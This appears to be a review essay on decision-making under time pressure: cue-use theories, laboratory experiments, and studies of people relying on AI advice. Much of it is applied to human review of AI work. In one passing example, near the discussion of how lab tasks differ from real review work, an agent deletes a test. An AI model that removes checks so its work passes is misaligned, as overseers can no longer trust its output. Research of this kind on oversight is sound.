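As the AI improves, a reviewer who follows this formula spends less time checking but lets faults through at the same rate, 0.85% of drafts, until the AI is good enough to go unchecked. Lijo calculates that a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra faults are included, provided the true rate is above 8.5%. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about 7 minutes, so a reviewer who is unsure should assume the higher rate. These figures depend on the assumed shape of the search, but Lijo shows that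 too much trust never leads to more checking or fewer missed faults, whatever the shape.

The model applies to a single draft, but most reviewers have a queue. Suppose the insurance reviewer has 60 routine letters with a 2% error rate and 60 complex ones with a 10% rate, and each missed mistake leads to a loss of 600 minutes. A six-minute check prevents an average loss of 10.8 minutes on a routine letter and 54 minutes on a complex one. Both checks prevent a larger loss than the time they take, but she has time for only 60 letters. She should check the complex ones and release the rest unread. The errors that remain in the routine letters are then due to having too few reviewers, and she could not prevent them by being more diligent.

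The person who saves time by skipping a check may not be the one who suffers the loss. Suppose only 60 of the 600 lost minutes fall on the reviewer, and customers and colleagues bear the rest. The 27-minute check then saves her time overall only if the error rate is above 45%. She could rationally skip checks at error rates where her employer would want every draft checked.

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, not people. A language model checked short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews at 2%, and looked up all nine figures in every review at 10% or more. It checked everything or nothing in nearly all the reviews, whereas the formula for partial checks predicts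 that checking increases gradually with the error rate. In another test, 30% of the briefs were faulty but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of those briefs, and in none when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment shows that one model can act on time penalties given in its instructions. People who review AI work seldom get such numbers and may not follow them if they do.

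Reviewers could estimate the error rate from past drafts, but someone would have to check many of them thoroughly. Lijo calculates that it takes about 67 faultless drafts in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5%, and 352 to be equally confident that it is below 0.85%.

### Automatic integration

Glöckner and Betsch argue that people combine information largely automatically, as they do when recognising a face, and that only searching for information is slow and deliberate. On this view, people don't have to ignore cues to save effort, and a hurried reviewer would still weigh everything she has noticed.

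They model this as a network in which each cue and each option is a node with an activation between −1 and 1. A link with a positive or negative weight joins each cue to the options it supports or opposes, and a strong negative link joins the options, because a person can choose only one. At every step each node receives an input, which is the sum of its neighbours' activations multiplied by the weights of the links. A node with activation a and a positive input I moves to

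a × 0.95 + I × (1 − a).

For a negative input, the last part becomes I × (a + 1). A node at 0.20 that receives an input of 0.10 rises to 0.27, and one that receives −0.10 falls to 0.07. The steps repeat until the activations settle. If the pattern is consistent enough, the person chooses the option with the highest activation. Otherwise, she looks for more information or reinterprets what she has.

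Because the links work in both directions, the leading option strengthens the cues that support it. A rater leaning toward answer A for its sources would start to see sources as a better sign of quality and B's completeness as less important. She would not notice the change, and her final choice would feel more clear-cut than the evidence was. Glöckner and Betsch warn that a consistent picture can still be wrong, as it would be if an agent's code and explanation rested on the same misreading.

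This theory predicts that people make the same choices they would make by weighting and adding up the cues they have seen. It also predicts that they take longer and feel less confident when the cues conflict, even if the number of cues is the same. Under a deadline, they may search less and accept a less consistent interpretation of the cues, but the theory predicts that they will not ignore a cue that is clearly visible.

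### Stopping at a threshold

According to a third account, people collect evidence until they have enough to decide. *Evidence Accumulation Models* (Evans and Wagenmakers, 2020) describes the common idea that evidence for each alternative builds up at some rate, and the person decides when one alternative reaches a threshold. *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making* (Hausmann and Läge, 2008) calls that threshold a desired level of confidence.

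The rater's task with a sources cue of validity 0.75 shows how the confidence threshold affects the choice. Only A lists its sources, while B is more complete and more plainly worded. If the rater wants to be 70% sure, she reads the sources cue, is 75% sure of A, and stops. If she wants to be 80% sure, she continues to the other cues. Completeness lowers her confidence in A to 56%, and wording lowers it to 46%. With no cues left, she chooses B because it is slightly more likely to be the better answer. She used the same process in both cases, but an observer would think she had switched from take-the-best to weighted addition.

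*Evidence accumulation in decision making* (Lee and Cummins) uses this idea to combine the two rules in one model, in which take-the-best is the case where a person stops as soon as they find any evidence. *Adjusting the Spanner* (Newell, Collins and Lee, 2007) compares the threshold to the jaws of an adjustable spanner, which fits different jobs without a box of separate tools. In this model, people therefore don't have to choose a strategy, but how they set the threshold still has to be explained.

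A deadline would lower the threshold for deciding, so reviewers would read fewer cues and make more mistakes. A slightly shorter deadline should cause slightly less reading, not a sudden change of method. In some versions of the theory, the threshold also falls while the reviewer is deciding, but researchers disagree about whether this happens. If it does, reviewers' weakest judgments will be on difficult items they have already spent a long time on.

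The model also differs from take-the-best on when people stop looking at cues. A rater who uses take-the-best stops at the first cue that separates the answers, however weak it is. Under the model, a rater who needs to be 80% sure will stop after a strong cue but continue after a weak one.

A reviewer's expectations also affect whether she reads a letter. If she knows that only 1% of letters are faulty, she is 99% sure that a letter is sound before she opens it. If she needs to be only 95% sure to approve it, she has no reason to read it. By Lijo's calculation, skipping the check saves time on average if a check takes 27 minutes and a missed fault wastes 600. If a missed fault wasted 6,000 minutes, checking would save time on average at any error rate above 0.45%, so her 95% threshold would be too low.

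### What each theory predicts

| Account | A deadline gets shorter | Visible cues conflict | A less valid warning appears on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and accuracy | The reviewer switches to a rule with fewer steps | With take-the-best she is no slower if the top cue decides | With take-the-best she ignores it if the top cue decides |
| Automatic integration | She searches less but weighs all she has seen | She is slower and less confident | It affects her judgment once she notices it |
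| Evidence accumulation | She stops at a lower level of confidence | She reads more cues, so she is slower | It matters only if she has not yet reached her threshold |

The last column has consequences for the design of review screens. If reviewers integrate cues automatically, displaying a warning they would not have looked for should help even when they are in a hurry. If they instead stop at the first good cue, the designer has to put the warning before that cue.

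Researchers can't easily tell from choices alone which account is right. Bröder and Newell acknowledge that an apparent change of strategy could equally be a change of threshold. Glöckner and Betsch point out that a person who weighs every cue she has, but has seen only one, will make the same choice as someone using take-the-best. A log showing that a reviewer looked at the test results and approved the code thirty seconds later is compatible with all three theories. To tell the theories apart, researchers need to control which cues people see, and record how long they take and how confident they are.

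## Laboratory experiments on deadlines and remembered cues

To control which cues people see, psychologists can use an information board, a table on a computer screen with a row for each option, a column for each cue and a closed box over every value. People have to open a box to see its value, and the computer records which boxes they open, in what order and for how long. Cues recalled from memory leave no such record, so researchers have to infer how people used them from their choices and response times. None of the experiments below involved AI; participants chose between gambles, countries or murder suspects.

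### Gambles against the clock

Before testing people, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, used a computer simulation to find out how people should decide under time pressure. They applied ten decision rules to random sets of two, five or eight options, each with two, five or eight attributes. One rule, weighted addition, takes an average of 28 elementary steps for two options with two attributes, and 400 for eight options with eight. To simulate time pressure, they stopped each rule after 150, 100 or 50 steps. If weighted addition ran out of steps, it chose the best option it had scored so far.

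The researchers then measured how much of the possible gain over guessing each rule achieved:

relative accuracy = (rule's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice).

Each term is the weighted sum of an option's attribute values. If a random choice is worth $4 on average, the best choice is worth $6 and the rule's choice is worth $5.50, the relative accuracy is (5.50 − 4)/(6 − 4), or 0.75.

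With a limit of 50 steps, the relative accuracy of weighted addition fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one type of problem. The average accuracy of elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Someone using this rule starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that falls below a cutoff, and continues with the next attribute until one option is left. Under the tightest limit, elimination by aspects was the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem.

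Weighted addition did badly because it scores one option completely before starting on the next, so time may run out before it reaches the best one. Similarly, a person with ten minutes to choose among eight flats would probably do better to compare all eight rents than to study two flats in detail.

Sixteen students at Duke University then chose from sets of four gambles on an information board. Each gamble had four possible outcomes, paying between one cent and $9.99. The outcome probabilities were the same for every gamble in a set, so the outcomes worked like cues and their probabilities like weights. Each student made 40 choices, 20 without a time limit and 20 with a 15-second limit. In a further study, ten students did the same task with a 25-second limit.

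| Average per choice | 16 students, no limit | 16 students, 15 seconds | 10 students, no limit | 10 students, 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds spent looking at values | 25.7 | 8.1 | 26.2 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of looking time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

Under both limits, the students read each value faster and opened far fewer boxes. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most important outcome, although under the 25-second limit this difference could have been due to chance.

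To find out whether the students also changed their rule, the researchers looked at the order in which the students opened boxes. Weighted addition requires moving from outcome to outcome within one gamble, while a rule like take-the-best requires comparing gambles on one outcome. The researchers subtracted the number of moves between gambles from the number within gambles and divided by the total, so a student who made 10 moves within gambles and 15 between them would score (10 − 15)/25 = −0.20. The average score fell from −0.22 without a limit to −0.28 with 15 seconds, which means the share of moves between gambles rose from 61% to 64%. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was no sign of a change with 25 seconds.

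Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first read faster, then read selectively, and change their rule only if that still isn't enough. This is a plausible reading of the two studies, but they test it only weakly, because the researchers compared two small groups and nobody worked under both time limits. Ten people are also too few to rule out a small change of rule at 25 seconds.

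The gambles influenced the order of search more than the time limit did. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, the first group's score fell from −0.12 to −0.37, about four times the change caused by the deadline. So the students were paying attention to how much each cue mattered, even though ignoring this would have taken no more effort.

The deadline reduced the quality of the students' choices at first. Average relative accuracy was 0.62 without a limit and 0.48 with a 15-second limit, but most of the loss occurred in the first 20 of the 40 choices. In the last 20, the students did about as well with the limit as without it. In sets where one outcome was much more likely than the others, students who compared gambles on one outcome at a time tended to choose better under the deadline, as the simulation had predicted, and worse without it.

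### When being slow is costly

Pressure can also come from opportunity cost. Someone who has ten minutes in total and earns a dollar for every correct answer loses the chance to earn more whenever she lingers on a question.

*Inferences under time pressure* (Rieskamp and Hoffrage, 2008) reports three studies in which participants searched an information board and then made a judgment from what they had found. In the first study, being slow was costly, and a rule that works like take-the-best predicted people's judgments best. The other two studies compared high and low time pressure, using either an opportunity cost or a time limit for each choice. The same rule predicted judgments best under high pressure of either kind, while weighted addition predicted them best under low pressure.

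A penalty for slowness can therefore have much the same effect as a deadline. However, the best-fitting rule describes the group as a whole, and some people may have used a different one.

People don't always adapt well to opportunity costs. In *When time is money*, Payne, Bettman and Luce asked participants to concentrate either on accuracy or on saving effort. Most adapted sensibly to the cost of delay, but the accuracy group had a lower expected payoff than the group saving effort. Their goal of accuracy conflicted with the need to decide quickly, since careful choices took time and time cost money.

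Other experiments suggest that people drop cues gradually as time pressure rises. In a 2024 study of how people and robots gather information, *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception*, the model that best described people's decisions used four features without time pressure, three under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure. *Satisficing in split-second decision making is characterized by strategic cue discounting* (2016), by Oh, Beck and colleagues, likewise describes people as discounting some cues when they have to decide almost at once.

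The evidence accumulation theory predicts a gradual reduction. But switching from a four-cue rule to a three-cue rule and then a two-cue rule would produce the same figures, so these results don't refute the effort and accuracy account.

Reading less can also make people more sensitive to a problem's wording. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that time pressure strengthened people's tendency to avoid risk when a choice is worded in terms of possible gains and to seek it when the choice is worded in terms of possible losses. Hurried participants searched less, and what they looked at matched the wording more closely, so they were less likely to see information that might have corrected their first impression.

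### Fewer cues, slower decisions

On an information board, a rule that uses fewer cues saves time because people have to open a box to see each value. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, tested what happens when all the values are visible from the start. They recruited 206 people online and asked them which of two developing countries would have the higher gross domestic product the following year. For each pair, the screen showed seven invented economic statistics, with a tick for the country that did better on each, a red cross for the other, and an equals sign for a tie.

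The researchers taught one group take-the-best and the other tallying, and gave both groups 72 practice pairs with feedback. They then measured how often people followed their assigned rule, with unlimited time and with a two-second limit. They had designed the pairs so that the two rules always led to different choices.

People in the tallying group followed their rule as well in two seconds as with unlimited time. Those in the take-the-best group followed theirs much less often under the limit and were slower overall. When hurried, their choices were predicted slightly better than chance by a model that used only the top cue and otherwise guessed, but not by models that used two or three cues. Take-the-best was also harder to learn or carry out. The researchers excluded 26 of the 99 people in that group for poor practice scores or too many missed deadlines, compared with one of the 107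 in the tallying group.

Take-the-best was slow because the order of the statistics changed from pair to pair. A participant had to remember which statistic was the most important, find it among the seven, and ignore the rest. Finding a particular label among seven in random order takes four readings on average. The hurried students in the gambling experiment needed about half a second per box, and at that speed the search alone would take the whole two seconds. People in the tallying group could ignore the labels and see at a glance which country had more ticks.

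In a second experiment, with 194 people, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love always listed the statistics from most to least important. They also replaced the coloured symbols with pairs of words, such as "better" and "worse", that differed from one statistic to the next. These changes made the most important cue easy to find and the total hard to see. The deadline now did more harm to the people who were tallying, which reversed the result of the first experiment.

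The earlier count of steps would not have predicted the first result, because it was based on the assumption that people know where to find the most valid cue and can ignore the others without effort.

Participants in the two experiments had no choice of rule, so the results don't establish which rule people prefer when they are in a hurry. Rieskamp and Hoffrage provide better evidence on that question, and in their studies hurried people's judgments looked more like take-the-best. The findings are compatible, because opening fewer boxes saves time when each cue has to be uncovered, but taking in the overall pattern may be quicker when all the cues are visible. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love suggest that people may pick whichever rule is easiest to use with a given display, but they did not test this.

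Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, reviewed studies in which participants could see all the cues and choose their own rule. Across these studies, researchers classified between 0% and 81% of participants as using a one-reason rule, such as take-the-best. The share tended to be higher in studies with many cues. In one of these, airport customs officers judged passengers from profiles listing details such as age, flight origin and amount of luggage. Take-the-best described the decisions of almost two thirds of the officers better than a rule that combined the cues.

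Pachur then varied the number of cues in two experiments and found that people used a one-reason rule more often with eight cues than with four. This may be because people can recognise up to about four objects at once but have to count larger numbers. Those who still tried to combine eight cues took a long time and made many mistakes. Using the same symbols for every cue did not change which rule people chose, so symbols may affect how well people carry out a rule more than whether they adopt it.

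### Cues from memory

People deciding from memory have to recall the cues before they can use them. Bröder and Schiffer (2003), in *'Take The Best' versus simultaneous feature matching*, studied this with an invented murder. Participants learned four facts about each of ten suspects, such as the breed of her dog and the type of jacket she wore, and practised until they got 90% right. They found out what witnesses had noticed at the scene only after this training. For example, four witnesses might agree that the murderer had a spaniel, but only two that she wore leather trousers. Participants could judge how much weight each cue deserved from the number of witnesses who agreed on it.

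The participants then compared every pair of suspects and decided which one was more likely to be guilty. In the memory conditions, the screen showed only names and portraits, so they had to recall everything else.

To infer which rule a person used, the researchers worked out what take-the-best, tallying and weighted addition would each choose for every pair. They assumed that people sometimes slip, and that the probability of a slip, ε, is the same for every pair. If a rule fails to predict k of a person's n choices, the likelihood of those choices under that rule is

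L = ε^k × (1 − ε)^(n − k),

which is largest when ε = k/n. Each person then received the label of the rule with the highest likelihood, or counted as guessing if no rule fitted well.

A high percentage of correct predictions is not enough to identify the rule someone uses, because different rules can predict the same choices. Suppose someone makes 100 choices, and take-the-best and tallying predict the same choice in 80 of them. She makes that choice in 76 of the 80. In the other 20, she follows take-the-best 17 times and tallying three times. Take-the-best therefore fails to predict 7 of her choices and tallying fails to predict 21, so the researchers label her a take-the-best user, even though tallying predicts 79% of her choices.

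Bröder and Schiffer classified 32 of the 50 participants (64%) in their first experiment as users of take-the-best. The table gives the figures for all four experiments in their article and for a larger experiment that followed.

| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Take-the-best users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, first | 50 | Second task, no second task | 72%, 56% |
| 2003, second | 50 | Cues from memory, cues on screen | 44%, 20% |
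| 2003, third | 50 | Cues as words, cues as pictures | 64%, 64% |
| 2003, fourth | 114 | Cues as words, cues as pictures | 47%, 26% |
| 2006 | 151 | Cues as words, cues as pictures | 70%, 36% |

The second experiment is the most direct test of memory. Eleven of the 25 people who had to recall the cues were classified as using take-the-best, compared with five of the 25 who could see them. In the first experiment, everyone had to recall the cues, and half also did a second task that took up working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds). Eighteen of the 25 people with the second task were classified as using take-the-best, compared with 14 of the 25 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

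Bröder and Schiffer (2006), in *Stimulus format and working memory in fast and frugal strategy selection*, tested whether some second tasks mainly affect people who learned the cues as words, and others mainly affect people who learned them as pictures. Psychologists often divide working memory into a part that directs attention, a part that holds words and sounds, and a part that holds images, and the researchers used tasks that interfered with each. A second task increased the use of take-the-best from about a third of participants to more than half, and the increase did not depend on the format of the cues. The researchers concluded that being busy makes recall take more effort whether people recall words or pictures.

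Response times provide separate evidence for these labels, which the researchers had assigned from choices alone. A person using take-the-best should take longer when she has to recall several cues before finding one that separates the suspects. A later analysis of 415 participants from the five experiments found that each further cue added about 1.3 seconds to the decisions of take-the-best users. It added only half a second for people who tallied and about a quarter of a second for those who used weighted addition or guessed. Bröder, Newell and Platzer (2010), in *Cue integration vs. exemplar-based reasoning in multi-attribute decisions from memory*, take this analysis as a sign that people recall cues one after another.

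### Cues that come to mind first

People don't necessarily recall the most valid cue first. In the five experiments, participants had learned the facts about each suspect in order of importance. A sixth experiment, with 82 people, varied whether these orders matched. When they did, 51% of participants were classified as using take-the-best, compared with 27% when they didn't. Another five of the 41 people in the mismatched condition seemed to use the cues in the order they had learned them. Their response times followed the same order and were shortest when the first cue they had learned distinguished the suspects, even though that cue was not the most valid.

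Pachur notes that later research also revised the explanation for the effect of pictures, attributing the effect to salience, meaning how strongly a cue catches the eye. In the earlier pictures, a less valid cue happened to be more salient than the most valid one. Researchers had first thought that pictures made it easier to retrieve and combine several cues.

The experiment behind that conclusion tested 67 students on suspects who differed in coats, tops, trousers and bags. In a pilot study, coats had been the most noticeable and bags the least. When the coat was the most valid cue and the bag the least, people who had seen pictures used take-the-best about as often as those who had read words. When the bag was the most valid cue and the coat the least, more people combined the cues. Those who still used take-the-best took longer than those who combined cues, although take-the-best users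 were faster in the other three conditions.

A noticeable cue apparently comes to mind whether or not it is useful, and ignoring it takes effort. This fits the automatic integration account, in which people weigh whatever they have noticed. However, the experiment had 67 participants across four conditions, and the difference in strategies was barely statistically significant. Some students may also have doubted that more witnesses would remember a bag than a coat. The researchers later reported the same effect with a story about forged paintings, which does not have that problem.

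### Disputes over the labels

The figures for take-the-best users depend on how researchers infer which rule each person used. Weighted addition and take-the-best often lead to the same choice, so researchers have to find pairs on which the rules differ, and there may be few. In the experiment with coats and bags, take-the-best led to a different choice from both tallying and weighted addition on only 8 of the 45 pairs. Participants saw each of these pairs twice, so whether a person counted as a take-the-best user depended largely on 16 choices.

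The method can also give a single label to someone who mixes rules. Suppose another person makes 100 choices. Take-the-best and tallying agree on 80 of the pairs, and she follows their shared prediction every time. On the other 20, she uses take-the-best 11 times and tallying nine times, so take-the-best mispredicts nine of her choices and tallying mispredicts 11. By the formula above, her choices are about 80 times as likely under take-the-best, so she is labeled a take-the-best user even though she used the two rules almost equally often on the pairs where they differ. The method assumes that each person has one rule and sometimes slips, so it counts every use of the other rule as a slip.

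The result also depends on which rules the researchers include. Bröder and colleagues taught participants the symptoms of patients with an invented tropical disease and asked which of two patients was sicker. Some participants learned whether each symptom was present (e.g. fever or no fever), while others learned which of two symptoms a patient had (e.g. fever or hypothermia). More people in the second group seemed to judge new pairs by their similarity to remembered patients, probably because it was less obvious which symptom indicated severe illness.

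In that similarity model, a remembered patient counts less with each difference from the patient being judged. If each difference reduces the remembered patient's weight to a fifth, a patient who differs in one symptom counts five times as much as one who differs in two. Someone who judges this way is not using take-the-best, tallying or weighted addition, but a researcher who tested only those three would have to assign her one of them or classify her as guessing. Bröder and colleagues acknowledge that any set of candidate strategies is only a sample of the possible ones.

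In *Cognitive integration of recognition information and additional cues in memory-based decisions*, Glöckner and Bröder (2014) tried to get around these problems by using response times and confidence as well as choices. Sixty-one students learned three facts about each of 16 American cities, such as whether a city was a state capital, and then judged which of two cities had more inhabitants. The network model of automatic integration best fitted 62% of the students and one-reason rules best fitted 32%, even though the students had to recall the cues.

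In an earlier study with the same cities, people could see the cues on the screen, and one-reason rules best fitted 22.5% of people. These rules were therefore more common when people had to remember the cues, as in the murder experiments, but the increase was much smaller than the rise from 20% to 44% that Bröder and Schiffer found. The city and murder experiments differed in more than the method of classification, because the students already knew some of the cities and could rely on having heard of them.

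People whose choices match take-the-best may still use other information. Pachur cites several studies in which cues they should have ignored under that strategy still affected their response times and confidence. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of take-the-best, but they are compatible with a person who usually follows the best cue and is slower and less certain when other cues disagree with it.

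Researchers still disagree about which account is right. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026) compares weighted averaging with probabilistic versions of take-the-best. *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* (2022) offers a single model of limited mental capacity as an alternative to separate rules. There is stronger evidence that people give more weight to fewer cues when recall is difficult than there is for any particular percentage of take-the-best users.

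### From the laboratory to review work

With an information board, as in review work, people have to spend time to obtain each cue. The insurance reviewer can't take in the claim file and the policy clause at a glance, as people could with the coloured ticks. Under pressure, she is therefore more likely to stop after the first useful check, like the participants in Rieskamp and Hoffrage's studies. If her screen displayed the results of all the checks, stopping early might save her little time.

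The memory experiments probably underestimate how hard it is to recall cues at work. Participants practised until they knew 90% of the facts, and the experiments then measured how they used what they knew. A programmer reviewing an agent's changes may have read the relevant instruction only once, an hour ago. She may give it too little weight because it is hard to recall, or she may have forgotten it. The details she does remember may be the first or most striking ones she read rather than the most useful.

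Most of the experiments used between three and eight cues, which the researchers chose in advance. A reviewer of AI outputs has to notice the cues herself. She can't decide how much weight to give the fact that an agent deleted a test, for example, if she hasn't thought to look for it.

Participants usually also knew how good each cue was, because the researchers told them or displayed the probabilities. A reviewer has to learn this from experience. If one cue points to the right judgment 75% of the time and another 65%, a reviewer who has learned the correct answer in 20 cases for each cue still has about a one in four chance of ranking them in the wrong order. If she rarely finds out which of her approvals were mistakes, she may need years to see 20 such cases.

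In several of these experiments, researchers measured whether people followed a rule, not whether their answers were correct. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love, for example, used invented statistics in their task and scored participants only on whether they did what their rule required. People who use take-the-best efficiently in the laboratory can therefore still make serious mistakes at work. A reviewer could follow the rule perfectly and still approve faulty letters if the cue she ranked first was a poor one.

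The participants also had to choose one of the options they were given, whereas most reviewers accept or reject a single item. None of these experiments measured a catch rate for rare faults, and a rule that works well for choosing between two countries may not help much in finding one faulty letter in a hundred.

Another difference is that the students had 15 seconds for each choice, so they couldn't save time on an easy gamble and use it on a hard one, but a reviewer with a queue of letters can. Researchers usually set a limit for each decision rather than for a set of decisions, according to *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of research on decision times. In an experiment by Gabaix and colleagues that set a limit for a set of tasks, people spent more time on the harder ones. A reviewer can do the same only if she can tell which letters are hard before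 reading them.

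## Experiments on AI advice under time limits

In the experiments on gambles, countries and murder suspects, people had to work out an answer from cues. An AI recommendation already contains an answer, so a hurried person can adopt it and stop, which amounts to take-the-best with the AI as the top cue. This saves time and often gives the right answer, but people with less time may also accept more wrong recommendations.

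Overall accuracy doesn't show whether time pressure makes people accept more of an AI's mistakes. If a deadline leads people to follow a good AI more often, they will accept more of its mistakes but also more of its correct answers, and their total score may even rise. Researchers therefore have to look separately at the items the AI got wrong.

### Advice shown at once or after a first answer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people recruited online to act as doctors to sick aliens. Participants saw each alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. In one case, the rules counted brain fog as low blood pressure and allowed tranquillisers for an alien with low blood pressure, migraine, thirst and bloating. Vitamins would also have worked, but they addressed fewer of the symptoms. Participants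 scored one point for the best medicine, half a point for a less effective one, and nothing for a wrong one.

Some participants had no AI, some saw a recommendation and a short explanation together with the puzzle, and others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A mixed group got one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it would have scored 0.70 on its own.

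To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One counted down the session. The other suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then counted into negative numbers. Participants could keep working after that, so the pressure came from the display rather than a cutoff. Those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation had another 20 seconds to reconsider once it appeared.

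In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who saw the recommendation with the puzzle did not accept significantly more bad advice under the timers. However, participants who had worked with timers kept up their speed after the timers were removed, so the later blocks without timers were a poor comparison. In the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers or without. The table gives the averages without timers, then with them. A "poor" recommendation is one that named a wrong or inferior medicine.

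| When participants saw advice | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Poor recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73, 0.73 | 76, 54 | 50%, 44% |

Under the timers, people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle accepted significantly more poor advice, although their score hardly changed. At these rates, about 40 of 100 recommendations would be poor. A person without timers would accept 16 of them and take just over two hours, while a person with timers would accept 24 and take a little over one hour. An employer who looked only at scores and speed would think the deadline did almost no harm. People without AI lost far more accuracy when hurried, so the advice also offset some of the deadline's effects.

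The 59% figure overstates how often people were badly misled, because half of the poor recommendations named a medicine that worked. Accepting one of those is a form of satisficing. Someone who accepted every workable medicine and rejected every wrong one would still score 50% on this measure.

Participants differed a good deal in how they used the advice. Swaroop and colleagues divided them into two equal groups by how much poor advice they accepted. Under the timers, the half that accepted more (the over-reliers) did better than people without AI but not significantly better than the AI alone, while the other half did better than both. The difference between the groups is partly true by definition, since accepting less bad advice improves the score. But the pattern held when the researchers classified people by their first ten minutes and scored them on their last ten, which suggests a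 fairly stable habit. Personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance only weakly. The researchers also report that over-reliers were quicker, but their correlation (−0.04) is too small to be significant in a sample of this size, so the figure may be a different statistic.

In the mixed group, participants who over-relied on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw its recommendation at once and 70% when they answered first. The others did about equally well either way and were usually faster when they saw it at once. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the best time to show advice depends on the person.

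Answering first does not always take longer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the same two arrangements for reading X-rays and, according to Swaroop and colleagues, found no difference in how long people took. They also cite it for the possibility that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to the advice, even when it is good.

### How often experts give way, and how far

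Experts doing familiar work may be harder to mislead than volunteers solving invented puzzles. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then assessed the same images again two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a real image-recognition system that was very accurate on about half the images and made many errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

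One type of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. They counted a judgment as overturned if the pathologist's first estimate was on the correct side but the AI's estimate and the pathologist's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 cases (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without. In another 29 cases, correct advice led a pathologist to fix a mistake.

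The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, but advice can overturn a correct judgment only when the person is right and the AI is wrong. If that was true in 100 of the 560 cases, for example, the pathologists abandoned their correct estimates in 38% of them. However, some pathologists would probably have changed their estimates after two weeks without any advice. The researchers could not subtract these changes because they had no group that made the second estimate unaided.

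The countdown did not make overturned judgments more frequent, but the errors in them were larger, averaging 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. For example, if the true figure is 15%, a pathologist first says 20%, and the AI says 40%, moving 49% of the way to the AI's figure takes her to 29.8%, while moving 55% of the way takes her to 31%. Both estimates are on the wrong side of 25%, so each counts as an overturned judgment, but the second is further from the true figure.

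But a stronger pull toward the AI can't easily explain the whole increase. In the example, it adds 1.2 points to the error, while the average error grew by 8.4 points. With only 19 cases in each condition and such widely varying errors, an increase of that size could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues gave only descriptive statistics for this comparison.

The evidence is firmer that the pathologists moved closer to the AI overall when hurried. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, their average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. Their confidence hardly changed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another analysis of these data, gives average confidence ratings of 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5.

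*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later article on the experiment, modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.57 for the pathologist and 0.41 for the AI without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. More experienced staff relied on the AI less. Staff who felt surer of an assisted estimate had usually moved closer to the AI's, but the AI's agreement may have made them more confident. The article extends the analysis of the same 28 people, so it is not an independent replication.

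Relying more on the AI under pressure can also be sensible. The pathologists' average error when working alone was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, it was 11.7 and 12.2. But they also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less strongly.

### Which part of the decision is hurried

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long participants had to form their own view of a problem and how long they had to decide what to do about an AI's recommendation. Participants gave a first answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. The effect of limiting time for the first answer depended on the task. A tight limit on the final decision usually made people less likely to follow the AI.

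The easiest response here differed from the one in the alien puzzles, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. When a recommendation comes with the problem, accepting it takes the least effort. Once a person has given an answer, keeping it takes the least effort, because changing it means comparing two answers. A hurried person may therefore accept a wrong recommendation in the first situation and ignore a correct one in the second. The answer-first group in the alien experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, since it accepted poor advice slightly more often under the timers. But that group had less time for both parts of the task, and Swaroop and colleagues did not test the parts separately.

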